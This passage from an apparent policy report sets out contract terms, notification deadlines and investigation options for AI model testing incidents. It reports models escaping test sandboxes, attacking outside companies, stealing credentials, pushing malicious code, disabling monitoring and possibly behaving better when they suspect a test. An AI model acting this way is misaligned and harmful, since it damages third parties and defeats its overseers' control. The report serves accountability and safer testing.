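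The PCI Council recommends that the tester and client agree on an end point for the test, since a tester without one may go further than the client expected. In one of its worked examples, testing can end once the tester can extract data from a database or get command-line access to a web server. The tester in that example must also notify the client before running attack code.

The rules should define "incident", name a main and a backup contact on each side, and state who may restart the test. Agreeing on the definition in advance prevents the evaluator from narrowing it after an incident. Scarfone and colleagues recommend stopping the test until the client has dealt with the problem and approved a restart, although often only work on the affected systems needs to stop.

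A common arrangement can hide an incident. The client may exempt the tester's machines from its alarms, and tell its security staff how to handle test activity so that nobody reports a simulated break-in to outside authorities. This is sensible during a normal test, but it also means the alarms won't go off if a tester's machine acts outside the rules or a criminal takes it over.

The tester's log may then be the only record. For each action, it should give the time, the tester's name, the tool, the command, and the source and target machines. A good log also protects the tester, because it can show that somebody else caused a crash.

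The PCI Council recommends that the tester keep this evidence for a period that fits the relevant laws and company rules, and provide it to the client on request. Scarfone and colleagues note that some clients deny outside testers access to all test data after the final report. That protects the client's secrets, but it leaves the client with the only evidence if client and tester later disagree about who caused damage.

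### When the tester finds an earlier break-in

Sometimes a tester discovers that a real intruder has already broken in. Scarfone and colleagues advise telling the client's named contact immediately and leaving the affected systems alone while the client responds. The PCI Council wants the rules of engagement to cover both past and active break-ins, for example by stopping the whole test until the client has resolved the break-in. If the tester reaches payment card data, it should notify the client at once, record exactly what it saw and how, and avoid copying the whole database.

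In both guides, the tester notifies the client. Any requirement to inform the police or a parent organisation belongs in the test plan, so if the plan omits it, the tester may not know whether they are free to contact either one.

Finding an earlier break-in can also embarrass the tester. If the intruder has been in the network for two years and the same firm tested it last year, the firm has found evidence that its own test missed the intruder. It therefore helps if the contract requires the tester to report a suspected intruder immediately, before anyone has worked out when the intruder arrived.

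### The Coalfire arrests in Iowa

In September 2019, Gary De Mercurio and Justin Wynn, penetration testers at the security firm Coalfire, were jailed for breaking into a courthouse that the Iowa Judicial Branch had hired them to test. De Mercurio and Wynn (2026) write in *De Mercurio and Wynn’s Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* that they were hired to test the branch's computers and buildings, and that their authority covered physical tests at five locations. According to a summary of Ars Technica's report on the case, the rules of engagement allowed them to pick locks as long as they did no significant damage.

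DeMercurio and Wynn got into the Polk County Courthouse and the building that houses the Iowa Supreme Court without anyone noticing. Early on September 11 they set off an alarm at the Dallas County Courthouse and showed their authorisation papers to the deputies who responded. Their lawyer writes in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (Diaz, 2026) that six law enforcement officials told them they were free to go. Then Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived and had them charged with burglary. They spent about 20 hours in jail.

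Leonard insisted that he controlled the courthouse and that only he could authorise such a test, according to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026). His claim had some basis, because Iowa's counties own and protect the courthouses and provide space in them for the state courts (Associated Press, 2019).

The client did not fully back its testers either. SC Media's *Burglary charges dropped against Coalfire pen testers* quotes the Judicial Branch's statement that it "did not intend, or anticipate" forced entry into a building. But the Associated Press reported that the contract seemed to outline plans to try to break into the courthouses. The state's Supreme Court hired a law firm to investigate, and Iowa Judicial Branch's *Iowa Supreme Court hires law firm for independent investigation* named the chief justice's counsel as the firm's liaison. According to the Associated Press, the firm concluded in October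 that the contract was ambiguous and that there had been misunderstandings about after-hours physical testing. The chief justice then issued new guidelines for security tests, according to KGLO's *New rules for cybersecurity tests after controversial courthouse break-ins*.

On October 29 the felony charges were reduced to criminal trespass. In *Coalfire CEO Tom McAndrew statement*, McAndrew (2019) called the situation "completely ridiculous" and promised to keep fighting. The county eventually dropped the case after talks with Coalfire. DeMercurio and Wynn sued for wrongful arrest and defamation (Goodin, 2026, *County pays $600,000 to pentesters it arrested for assessing courthouse security*, Ars Technica). They settled for $600,000 on January 21, 2026, more than six years after the arrests.

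The settlement ended the lawsuit without a ruling, so it doesn't quite confirm that the two men's work was authorised, as they say it does. Whether the state courts could authorise entry into a county building is a separate question from whether the sheriff should have arrested two people carrying the client's papers. A person who enters without valid permission isn't necessarily a burglar, because burglary requires criminal intent. The size of the payment suggests that the county saw a serious risk of losing at trial.

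### Why a client cannot consent for someone else

Consent is valid only if it comes from someone with the right to give it. The Judicial Branch could let Coalfire attack its own computers, and it could have promised not to sue over the damage. But Dallas County owned the building and was not a party to the contract, and two parties cannot suspend the criminal law by agreement. The signed papers satisfied the deputies, who wanted to know whether the testers were honest, but not the sheriff, who thought the client had no authority to sign them.

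Computer systems often have several owners too. A company may keep its customer records on a cloud provider's machine that also holds other businesses' records. Scarfone and colleagues advise that when part of a client's network belongs to someone else, or several organisations share a system, the other owners should usually consent in writing. The PCI Council tells clients to get the hosting company's approval before the test if their service agreement requires it.

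Unlike the county, the companies that AI models attacked in 2026 could not have been asked for consent, because nobody had planned to test them. A contract between the developer and the evaluator can't supply that consent afterwards. It can only require precautions to keep the test away from third parties and specify who warns and compensates them if the precautions fail.

### Indemnities, liability caps and insurance

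An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. A liability cap limits how much one party can claim from the other. Scarfone and colleagues suggest that lawyers help draft such terms, particularly for intrusive tests, and that clients ask outside testers to carry some of the risk. These terms bind only the parties who sign them, so an outside company whose server the test damages can still claim its full loss where the law allows. The cap affects only how the evaluator and client divide the bill.

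An evaluator that must pay for all the damage from an accident has a strong reason to hide it, and one that pays for none has less reason to prevent accidents. Capping the evaluator's liability only for incidents it reports on time reduces both problems.

Suppose a test does $3 million of damage to an outside company through the evaluator's fault, and the client compensates the victim. The contract caps the evaluator's liability to the client at $1 million, but removes the cap if the evaluator conceals an incident. The evaluator then owes $1 million if it discloses the incident and $3 million if it is caught concealing it, so concealment has a lower expected cost only if the chance of being caught is below one in three. If the cap applied either way, concealment would have a lower expected cost unless the evaluator was certain to be caught.

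An evaluator with 50 employees may have little to pay with apart from its insurance, so the client should ask for proof of cover. The client should also ask the insurer in writing whether the policy covers harm that an AI model causes to third parties during a test. Liability policies commonly require the policyholder to report a possible claim promptly, and many forbid it to admit liability without the insurer's consent. A warning can be useful without admitting liability, for example by telling a company when its server received hostile traffic and which passwords to change. The contract should require a policy that allows such warnings.

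### The case for confidentiality and the case against it

Outside testers often sign nondisclosure agreements, which forbid them to share sensitive information with anyone the client has not approved. Read literally, these agreements could bar a tester from telling a third party that the test broke into its server.

There are still good reasons for secrecy. Scarfone and colleagues warn that test data would give an attacker a blueprint of the client's network and its weaknesses. A client that expected the results to become public might also exclude its most fragile systems, which most need testing. AI developers have unreleased models to protect, and an evaluator's notes may explain how to get past a model's safeguards. Early accounts can be wrong, as Anthropic's July explanation of its incidents partly was. The victim may also want the incident kept private, at least until it has fixed the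 vulnerability.

These are reasons to keep technical details from the public, in most cases for a limited time. They are much weaker reasons to keep a victim from learning that someone has its passwords, or another client from learning that its tests run in the same faulty environment. Secret terms also make it hard to judge an evaluator's silence, as with Irregular's unpublished contracts. The Coalfire settlement, by contrast, was open because a public body was involved. Diaz states that the settlement has no confidentiality clause and leaves both men free to discuss the case.

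A single broad confidentiality clause can't serve all these purposes, so the contract should deal with four matters separately:

- **Ownership of findings.** The client can reasonably own what the evaluator learns about its model or network. A fault in the evaluator's own test environment is not the client's secret, and the evaluator should be free to describe it.
- **Publication.** If the evaluator needs permission to publish anything at all, the client can keep an incident secret by not replying. The contract can list a few facts that need no permission, such as the date and cause of the incident.
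- **Editing and delay.** OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research sensibly separates confidential information from findings that are merely unfavourable. A right to delay also needs an end date, or it works as a veto.
- **Warnings to other clients.** The evaluator can describe a shared fault without naming the client whose test revealed it. With only four clients, the others may guess, but a developer that uses a shared environment should accept that risk because it benefits from the same warnings.

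### Guidance for AI tests

The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report is mainly about how to carry out outside assessments and only briefly covers the terms between developer and assessor. It says assessors should honour confidentiality agreements and follow strict data rules, and it advises developers to give them only the minimum information necessary. It leaves protocols for sharing findings to future work and has no terms for harm that an assessor's own test causes. The omission is understandable because the report came out almost a year before the incidents became public, but a client that used it as a contract checklist would miss most of what the penetration testers' guides cover.

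Australia's national cyber security agency has since dealt with the test environment itself. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to the risks three days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. On November 12 it published *Securing AI testing environments*, which covers tests where a model can run code, use credentials or reach a network, or where the developer has reduced the model's safeguards. The agency advises testers to:

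- work out in advance how a model could misuse its tools, permissions or network access;
- limit permissions, and use short-lived credentials that staff can quickly revoke;
- rehearse emergency shutdowns, and make sure operators can isolate systems or stop a test;
- use the lessons of incidents to improve later tests.

It also warns against relying solely on prompts or the model's own safeguards.

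When a developer and an evaluator run a test together, someone has to be responsible for each of these precautions. Otherwise, if a model starts attacking a third party, each company may assume that the other is watching. The same agency's earlier advice on AI suppliers, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025), told organisations to put cyber security requirements into contracts and set out how the parties share responsibility. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* points out that the law has no settled standard of care for AI evaluations. This makes a contract especially useful, because it lets the parties enforce precautions that would otherwise only be good practice.

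Contract terms on internet access need careful wording. Frontier Security, a US testing firm, found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had copied the answers to a hacking test from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The test environment blocked most of the web, but its list of sites permitted for software maintenance left GitHub reachable. This setup would have satisfied a contract that promised "no general internet access".

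### Model clauses

The clauses below are starting points for a lawyer, and their time limits are illustrative. Any shorter legal deadline would override them. A note after each clause describes its likely effect in the environment that Irregular ran for four developers, where the test machines had an unintended internet connection.

1. **Network limits and targets.** *The evaluator lists every outside address that the test machines can reach. In the 24 hours before each test, it shows the client that they can reach nothing else and that no real organisation uses a simulated target's name or web address. The client's instructions to the model must match the list.* Trying to load any public website from a test machine would have revealed the open connection, and a domain search should have found the real company that shared the fictional one's name. The check would not stop every escape. In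 the Hugging Face case OpenAI's models had no direct internet access and got out through an unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with code packages.

2. **Stopping.** *If either party suspects that a test has reached an outside system, the evaluator stops every test in that environment within one hour. A client's tests restart only when the named contacts on both sides agree in writing.* Irregular would have had to halt work for all four developers, not just the one that noticed the problem. It usually had 48 to 72 hours to deliver results, so each contract would also need to extend the deadline after a stop. Otherwise the evaluator would have to choose between safety and a late report.

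3. **Notice between the parties.** *Whoever first suspects an incident tells the other within 24 hours, before working out whose fault it was. Neither may end the contract because of an incident reported on time.* Anthropic found the first suspicious transcripts on a Thursday and told Irregular on the following Monday. The clause would have required notice by Friday, so other developers' tests would not have run over the weekend with the fault still in place.

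4. **Warning victims.** *Either party may warn an affected third party without the other's permission, and they must make sure that one of them does so within 24 hours of identifying it.* Anthropic took about three days to start contacting the organisations that its models had attacked. Models from different developers had attacked the same web address, so its owner could have received several separate warnings. Irregular was best placed to combine them.

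5. **Warning other clients.** *Within 48 hours of learning of a fault, the evaluator describes it to every client that has used the environment, without naming the client whose test revealed it.* Irregular notified OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic, which would roughly have met this limit. The clause would have set the same deadline for Meta and Google, and the written notices would show whether Irregular kept to it.

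6. **Logs.** *The client receives its own logs as the test runs and checks them for outside contact within seven days. Both parties keep them for two years, or longer if a dispute or investigation begins.* The January incident came to light only in August, so a company that deleted its logs after six months could have lost the evidence. The seven-day check matters as much as the storage, because a stored transcript is no use until somebody reads it. Copies also help if the matter reaches court. ComplexDiscovery notes that US federal courts can penalise a party that fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic records for a lawsuit.

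7. **Publication.** *Fourteen days after learning of an incident, the evaluator publishes its cause, its dates and the number of clients affected. A client may correct errors and remove its name or security details. It may ask for one extension of seven days if a victim is still at risk.* Irregular's account would have been due on August 10, only a few days before it actually appeared. The larger change would have been in what it contained. If Irregular had told all four developers by late July, as it later said, it would have had to give the number as four, and readers would have known about another affected client more than a month before Google confirmed its incidents.

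8. **Paying for damage.** *Each party pays for the harm that its own breach of these terms causes, up to an agreed cap. The cap does not protect a party that knowingly missed a deadline for giving notice.* With a signed list of reachable addresses, Irregular and its clients would have had less to argue about. An open connection missing from the list would have been Irregular's breach, and a prompt that contradicted the list would have been the developer's. If both had contributed to the same break-in, they would still have had to agree on how to split the bill, but the victim would not have had to wait for them to do so before receiving a warning.

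## Whom to notify after an incident, and when

After a testing incident, somebody has to stop the test and save the evidence, tell the client, warn the affected third parties, tell other clients exposed to the same fault, inform the authorities and publish an account. Contracts can set a deadline for each step, but the law sets deadlines for only a few. The AI statutes in California, New York and the EU make developers responsible for reporting, so an evaluator such as Irregular may have no legal deadline.

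The order is only a default. Warnings to victims and to other clients can go out in the same hour, and if someone might get hurt, the emergency services come first.

### Stopping the test and telling the client

Staff should disconnect the test machines from every network but leave them switched on, because shutting them down can erase evidence in memory. They should copy the transcripts, network logs and settings before anyone repairs the fault. They also need to find whatever the model left elsewhere. Anthropic wrote in July that Mythos 5 had sent a security company's credentials to a collection point the model had set up. Stopping the test would not have made those credentials safe.

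An evaluator with a tight deadline gains from letting the test finish. The only good reason to delay disconnecting the machines is to capture evidence that would be destroyed by doing so, and capturing it should take minutes.

Whichever of the evaluator and the client notices the incident first then tells the other. The message needs to state what somebody saw, when, and in which environment, but it doesn't need to explain why it happened. Waiting gives the evaluator time to prepare an explanation that suits it, or the client time to check whether its model or prompt will look bad. Spending a few hours checking that odd traffic was real is reasonable, but waiting for a full analysis is harder to defend, because the other party may hold the logs that would show what happened.

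### Warning victims and other clients

A victim needs to know when the attack happened, where it came from, which accounts and data the model reached, and which passwords to change. The victim also needs a way to check that the warning is genuine, since an unexpected message about a break-in looks a lot like a scam. If the model may have taken email passwords, the evaluator or developer should phone the victim rather than send an email.

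Both companies gain from delaying notification, because a victim that doesn't know about an attack can't sue or go to the police. The best excuse for delay is that the right person is hard to find. Anthropic was still trying to reach one of the three organisations when it published its account on July 30.

The people who run shared services also need a warning. Anthropic notified PyPI's team, which runs the public registry where Mythos 5 had posted its malicious package, and gave them technical details for recognising the attack. The package was online for about an hour, long enough to run on systems the model had not targeted. An incident can therefore easily have more victims than intended targets.

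Usually only the evaluator knows which other clients used the faulty environment. It gains from repairing the fault quietly, and the client that found the problem may prefer its competitors not to know. A warning to the other clients need not name that client, so confidentiality is no reason to delay it. Irregular told Martin in August that it was developing a white paper on how to contain such tests. The paper may well improve later tests, but a client whose model might already have broken into something needs the dates of the fault so it can search its own records.

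### Informing authorities and publishing

A report to an authority can start an investigation, so both companies have a reason to delay reporting. Uncertainty about the facts is a weak excuse for delay, at least in California and New York. Both states ask for only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Both also let the developer amend the report later.

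Publication comes last so that victims have time to fix the vulnerability. Nearly everyone involved gains from delaying it, but delay harms people who rely on the evaluator's other work. A delay is legitimate while a victim is still exposed or the basic facts are in doubt. A few weeks is often enough for a first account. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), on August 4 two testing organisations, including the UK AI Security Institute, reported attempts in July to compromise outside systems. The institute had no paying clients to consult, which probably made prompt reporting easier.

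### Critical safety incidents in California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. It covers "frontier developers", meaning those that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from a database of AI laws, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

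- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or their alteration or theft, if death or bodily injury results;
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
- a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

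A catastrophic risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. An unsupervised cyberattack is one of the listed causes, but it counts only if it could cause harm on that scale.

Only one of the definition's four items has an exclusion for evaluations. The item on deception applies only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", so a developer need not report that a model tried to deceive it in a test for deception. If a model secretly disabled its developer's monitoring during a hacking test, that might still count, because the test wasn't designed to elicit deception. Most testing incidents fall outside the law because they do too little harm.

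New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's text of the incident definition has the same four items and the same exclusion, but the deadline is much shorter. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives a developer 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. The state opened its registration portal for large developers on November 10, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also passed a law with incident reporting.

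Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million face fines for failing to report. The maximum in California is $1 million per violation, and in New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In California, only the attorney general can bring a case for the fines. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives victims no right to sue, and it allows a large developer to argue that someone else, possibly its evaluator, was responsible for the harm.

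Neither state requires the developer to warn victims or other developers. The reports are exempt from public records law, and the summaries that California will produce from 2027 and New York from 2028 must be anonymous. A developer could therefore meet every deadline without the company its model attacked learning of the incident.

Neither law gives the evaluator a duty to report. It may report as a member of the public, but California's office is only required to review developers' reports. New York could require more, because Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) lets the state office consider further reporting requirements, including information after an incident. In California, a large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it responds to critical safety incidents, and the state can fine it for breaking that framework. If a developer promised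 in its framework to warn the victims of smaller incidents as well, the state could probably enforce that promise.

### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The EU's threshold is lower. Under the AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

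- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act's voluntary code of practice gives developers who sign it two days to make a first report of disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other harms. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. The Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, which has little bearing on a hacking test.

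The Act's exclusion for testing is much broader than California's. It covers "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions. It is unclear whether a test meant to be sealed becomes real-world testing if the model accidentally reaches the internet. Signatories to the code also promise to manage risks before release, so a signatory that relied on the exclusion could still be breaking that promise.

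These duties apply to the model's provider, not to an evaluator that only tests it. Developers risked little by missing them in July 2026, because the EU could not fine model providers until August (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026).

### Data-breach law

Data-breach laws apply whether a criminal or an AI model took the data, and neither the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) nor California's breach law has an exclusion for AI tests. The GDPR defines a breach as a security failure that leads to "accidental or unlawful destruction, loss, alteration, unauthorised disclosure of, or access to" personal data. The organisation that controls the data must notify its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. California requires a business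 to tell affected residents within 30 days when someone without authority acquires certain unencrypted information, such as a name with a social security number.

The duty to notify falls on the organisation whose system the model entered. That organisation can't notify anyone until it learns of the intrusion, so a developer or evaluator that stays quiet also keeps the organisation's customers from finding out. The evaluator has its own duty to notify if an intruder takes personal data from its files, which might include data that a model copied during a test.

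### The deadlines applied to the Irregular case

The table applies each rule to Anthropic's first three incidents. It uses July 24 as the discovery date, because Anthropic had identified all three by then, and July 27 as the date two of the victims learned what had happened.

| Rule | Who would report | Deadline | Was a notice due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, 15 days | Anthropic | August 8 | Probably not, since nobody has reported a death, an injury or a billion-dollar loss |
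| RAISE Act, 72 hours | Anthropic | July 27 | No, because the act was not in force, and the harm was probably too small anyway |
| EU code, five days | Anthropic | July 29 | Unclear |
| GDPR, 72 hours | The organisation attacked | July 30 | Only if the GDPR covers it and the breach put people at risk |
| California breach law, 30 days | The organisation attacked | August 26 | Only if the model took protected information about California residents |

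Anthropic saw the first suspicious transcripts on July 23. If those were enough for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, New York's reporting deadline would have been July 26, before Anthropic had told anyone.

Irregular notified OpenAI on July 29, so OpenAI's reporting deadlines would have been August 1 in New York, August 3 under the EU code and August 13 in California. Irregular says it notified every developer in late July. If so, Google's California deadline would have been August 15 at the latest, more than a month before Google confirmed its incidents. Anthropic and OpenAI published before their California deadlines, so a duty under California's SB 53 would not have made them disclose sooner. It might have made Google report sooner, but only confidentially.

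Based on the public facts, none of these laws required Irregular to notify anyone. Any deadline it had for telling Meta or Google about the fault would have come from its contracts.

The largest gaps in the public information concern the victims: where they are based, whether the several hundred rows of data that Opus 4.7 reached were about people, and what was in the records it deleted. How the EU rules apply also depends on which models were already on the European market when the tests ran. A developer may have filed a confidential report anyway, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

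Every deadline in the table starts when a company discovers an incident or becomes aware of it, so none began for the January incident until Anthropic found it in August. A company that doesn't read its logs has nothing to report, and none of these deadlines penalises it for failing to look. Detection is often weak. According to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, testing organisations such as METR have told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on prompts to restrain them.

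### Where to set the reporting threshold

A threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion would exclude almost every incident in 2026, but a rule that covered every instance of bad behaviour would overwhelm the people reading the reports. In *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in September, ranging from attempts to avoid monitoring to hijacked websites. Some attempts failed, some came from tests that deliberately provoked misbehaviour, and most were not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

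Developers run so many tests that even a low rate of escape attempts produces a large number of them. Mills cites a figure from Anthropic's documentation for Opus 5.5, which tried to escape its test environment in 1.5 per cent of runs. At that rate, 100,000 runs would produce 1,500 attempts. Ordinary tests should produce far fewer, because the figure comes from experiments in which the model could not finish the task without escaping.

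A more practical threshold is whether the model got into, changed or took something from a system whose owner had not agreed to the test. Only six runs in Anthropic's July review would have met this threshold, few enough to report individually. Applying it doesn't require an estimate of the damage, which is often the last thing to be established. It also applies equally to break-ins at small and large companies.

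The evaluator can report contained attempts and mere scanning to the client and the regulator as regular counts, sorted by type. Criminals and researchers constantly scan internet-connected machines, so a warning would not have been useful to most owners of the 9,000 targets that Anthropic's research model scanned. But the owner of the one application that the model broke into did need a warning.

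A threshold must also specify what to count. Anthropic described six runs as three incidents, while the UK AI Security Institute counted 19 separate actions by two models. An evaluator that wants to report fewer incidents can group its runs by cause. Rules that also require the number of runs and the number of affected organisations make this harder.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its models' attack on Hugging Face. The suit relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, so it doesn't depend on SB 53's definition of an incident. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and obstructed the state's investigation. According to Xinhua's *California sues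 OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI had admitted to the state that it lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, and by the state's count it had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. No court has ruled on the allegations.

California is using OpenAI's admission against it, and Boone reports that the complaint also draws on findings OpenAI published about agents disabling their monitoring (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The case could discourage disclosure, since a lawyer at another developer or at an evaluator might well advise saying less. OpenAI told Boone that the suit singled it out over a problem every major developer has identified, and pointed to the detailed reports it had published.

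But the state is also suing over what OpenAI left out, complaining that the company answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted letters. If OpenAI had disclosed all 80 incidents, the state would have had more evidence about the company's testing but a weaker claim of concealment. Which effect is stronger will depend on whether the court penalises the loss of control itself or the misleading statements about it.

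The fines may not matter much. Xinhua reports a maximum of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, though the court could count violations differently. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender profits and change how it tests models, either of which could cost far more.

### Protection for people who report

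SB 53 protects staff who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not retaliate against them, or use a contract to silence them, if they report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to the organisation that the model attacked.

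This law gives an evaluator's employees much less protection. It doesn't specify whose employees it covers, so a tester might argue that a developer can't enforce a confidentiality agreement against them. But the ban on retaliation binds only frontier developers, so a tester dismissed by an evaluator would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects reports of suspected legal violations, so it may not protect a tester who reports an incident that no law required the evaluator to report.

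The RAISE Act has no section on retaliation, but New York's general whistleblower law protects employees and some contractors. The state's attorney general also runs a portal that accepts anonymous complaints from AI workers and others with information, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). Anonymity may not help much at a 50-person evaluator where perhaps three people saw the logs.

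EU law gives evaluators more protection. Its whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and they protect people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers as well as its own staff. A tester at an outside evaluator could therefore report a developer that failed to disclose a serious incident. The tester would still need reasonable grounds to believe that the Act applied, and it may not apply to an incident in a test of an unreleased model.

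## Who should investigate an incident

After the first warnings have gone out, someone has to work out why the incident happened, how far it went and whether there were others like it. The evaluator or the client can do this alone, they can do it together, or they can bring in an outside body. The table gives the usual trade-offs for an AI testing incident.

| Investigator | Speed | Access to evidence | Cost | Conflict that remains |
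|---|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator | Hours or days for a first account | Its own settings, network logs and staff, but not always the model's full transcripts | Mainly staff time | It judges its own work, and has other clients to protect |
| The client | Hours or days for a first account | The model, the prompts and usually the transcripts, but not the evaluator's internal records | Staff time and computing | It would rather blame the test environment than its model |
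| Both together | Slower, because they must agree on a method | The fullest | Two teams | Both may want to save the relationship |
| An outside body | Weeks or months | Whatever the parties hand over, unless a law compels them | The highest, whoever pays | It may depend on one of the parties for access or future work |

The party that holds the logs can investigate first and establish the basic facts in days, and an outsider can test its explanation later.

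### When the evaluator or client investigates

Anthropic reviewed its own records quickly but missed the January incident, which staff found only when they collected transcripts for METR. They might have found it anyway, but preparing records for an outsider gave them a reason to go through the files again.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) investigated its own testing incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. The model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. AISI (2026) identified the incident in July, published a first report on August 4 and published a study of the model's behaviour on October 23, the same day as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Both October reports concentrate on why the model misbehaved. AISI had decided to leave internet access on, which was its normal practice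 at the time, and an outside investigator would probably have spent longer on whether that decision was reasonable.

METR investigates other organisations' incidents and has also had to examine its own tests. METR (2026) wrote on August 31 that an initial scan had found no evidence of AI agents hacking third parties during its evaluations, and promised a fuller account. This is somewhat reassuring, but METR itself chose what to scan and what would count as evidence.

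A joint investigation lets each party use records that only the other holds. Neither Irregular nor Anthropic, for instance, had enough evidence on its own to explain why the prompts and the network settings contradicted each other. But two companies that want to keep working together may settle on an explanation that embarrasses neither, such as a misunderstanding, whether or not it is true.

AISI and Anthropic avoided this by writing separate reports. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether newer Claude models behaved better when researchers replayed the scenario because of improved training or because the models suspected a test. A single agreed text might well have hidden that disagreement. Evaluators and clients can get most of the benefit of a joint investigation by sharing all their evidence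 and publishing their conclusions separately.

### The payment-card industry's rule

The payment-card industry does not let the firm that assessed a company's security investigate a breach at that company. Companies that handle card payments must meet a common security standard, and many hire an approved assessor to check that they do. If criminals steal card data from a company, the card brands can require it to hire a PCI Forensic Investigator, a firm that the PCI Security Standards Council has approved for this work.

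Visa's guide for breached businesses, *What To Do If Compromised*, sets a broad independence requirement that excludes any investigator affiliated with the business and any firm that has served it as an assessor, adviser, consultant, security monitor or earlier forensic investigator. The requirement is meant to keep firms from reviewing their own work (the self-review threat), since an assessor may have approved the weakness that let the thief in.

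The investigator must also give its report to the card brands, so the business cannot keep an unwelcome report to itself. But the business still chooses the investigator from the approved list and pays for the work. The main check on this influence is the Council's power to remove an investigator from the list, which would make it lose far more than one client. The Council revises its programme guide and qualification requirements from time to time, so a contract that borrows the rule should set its own look-back period and reporting deadlines.

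This rule would be hard to apply strictly to AI, because so few firms are qualified that excluding every one with a past tie to the client might leave no competent investigator. A narrower rule would exclude anyone who designed, ran or approved the test in question, and would require the investigator to disclose its other work for either party.

### Trustwave, Affinity Gaming and Heartland

Trustwave, a US security company, has faced claims over both assessing companies and investigating breaches, which the card industry separates. Affinity Gaming accused it of investigating a breach badly, and Heartland's insurers accused it of assessing Heartland badly before a breach.

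Affinity Gaming, a casino operator, hired Trustwave in October 2013 to investigate a theft of customers' card data and help stop it. Trustwave finished the following January and reported that the breach was contained. Affinity sued Trustwave in federal court in Nevada in December 2015. Its complaint alleged that a later penetration test by Ernst & Young found suspicious activity, and that Mandiant, another security firm, then found that the intruders' access had continued. It also alleged that Trustwave had examined only a small part of Affinity's systems. Trustwave denied the claims.

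In January 2009 Heartland Payment Systems, which processed card payments for shops and restaurants, disclosed a breach in which criminals had stolen the details of more than 100 million cards. Trustwave had assessed Heartland's compliance with the card industry's standard before the theft. Nine years later two insurers, Lexington and Beazley, tried to recover from Trustwave the $30 million they had paid Heartland. They alleged that Trustwave had wrongly certified Heartland as compliant and had missed signs of the attack. Trustwave rejected this and asked a Delaware court to declare that it owed the insurers nothing.

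Neither dispute produced a trial verdict that Trustwave's work was poor, so the accusations remain unproven in court. The accusers also had interests. Affinity and the insurers wanted money. Mandiant was a competitor called in to check Trustwave's work, so it had some reason to find fault, though it could still have been right.

The separation rule would have kept Trustwave from investigating Heartland's breach, because Trustwave would have been reviewing its own certification. The rule would not have helped Affinity, which complained about the investigation itself. An independent investigator can still examine too few machines or declare too soon that an intrusion is over, and a second firm can check the investigator's work only if the client has kept the evidence.

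### How legal privilege affects what investigators write

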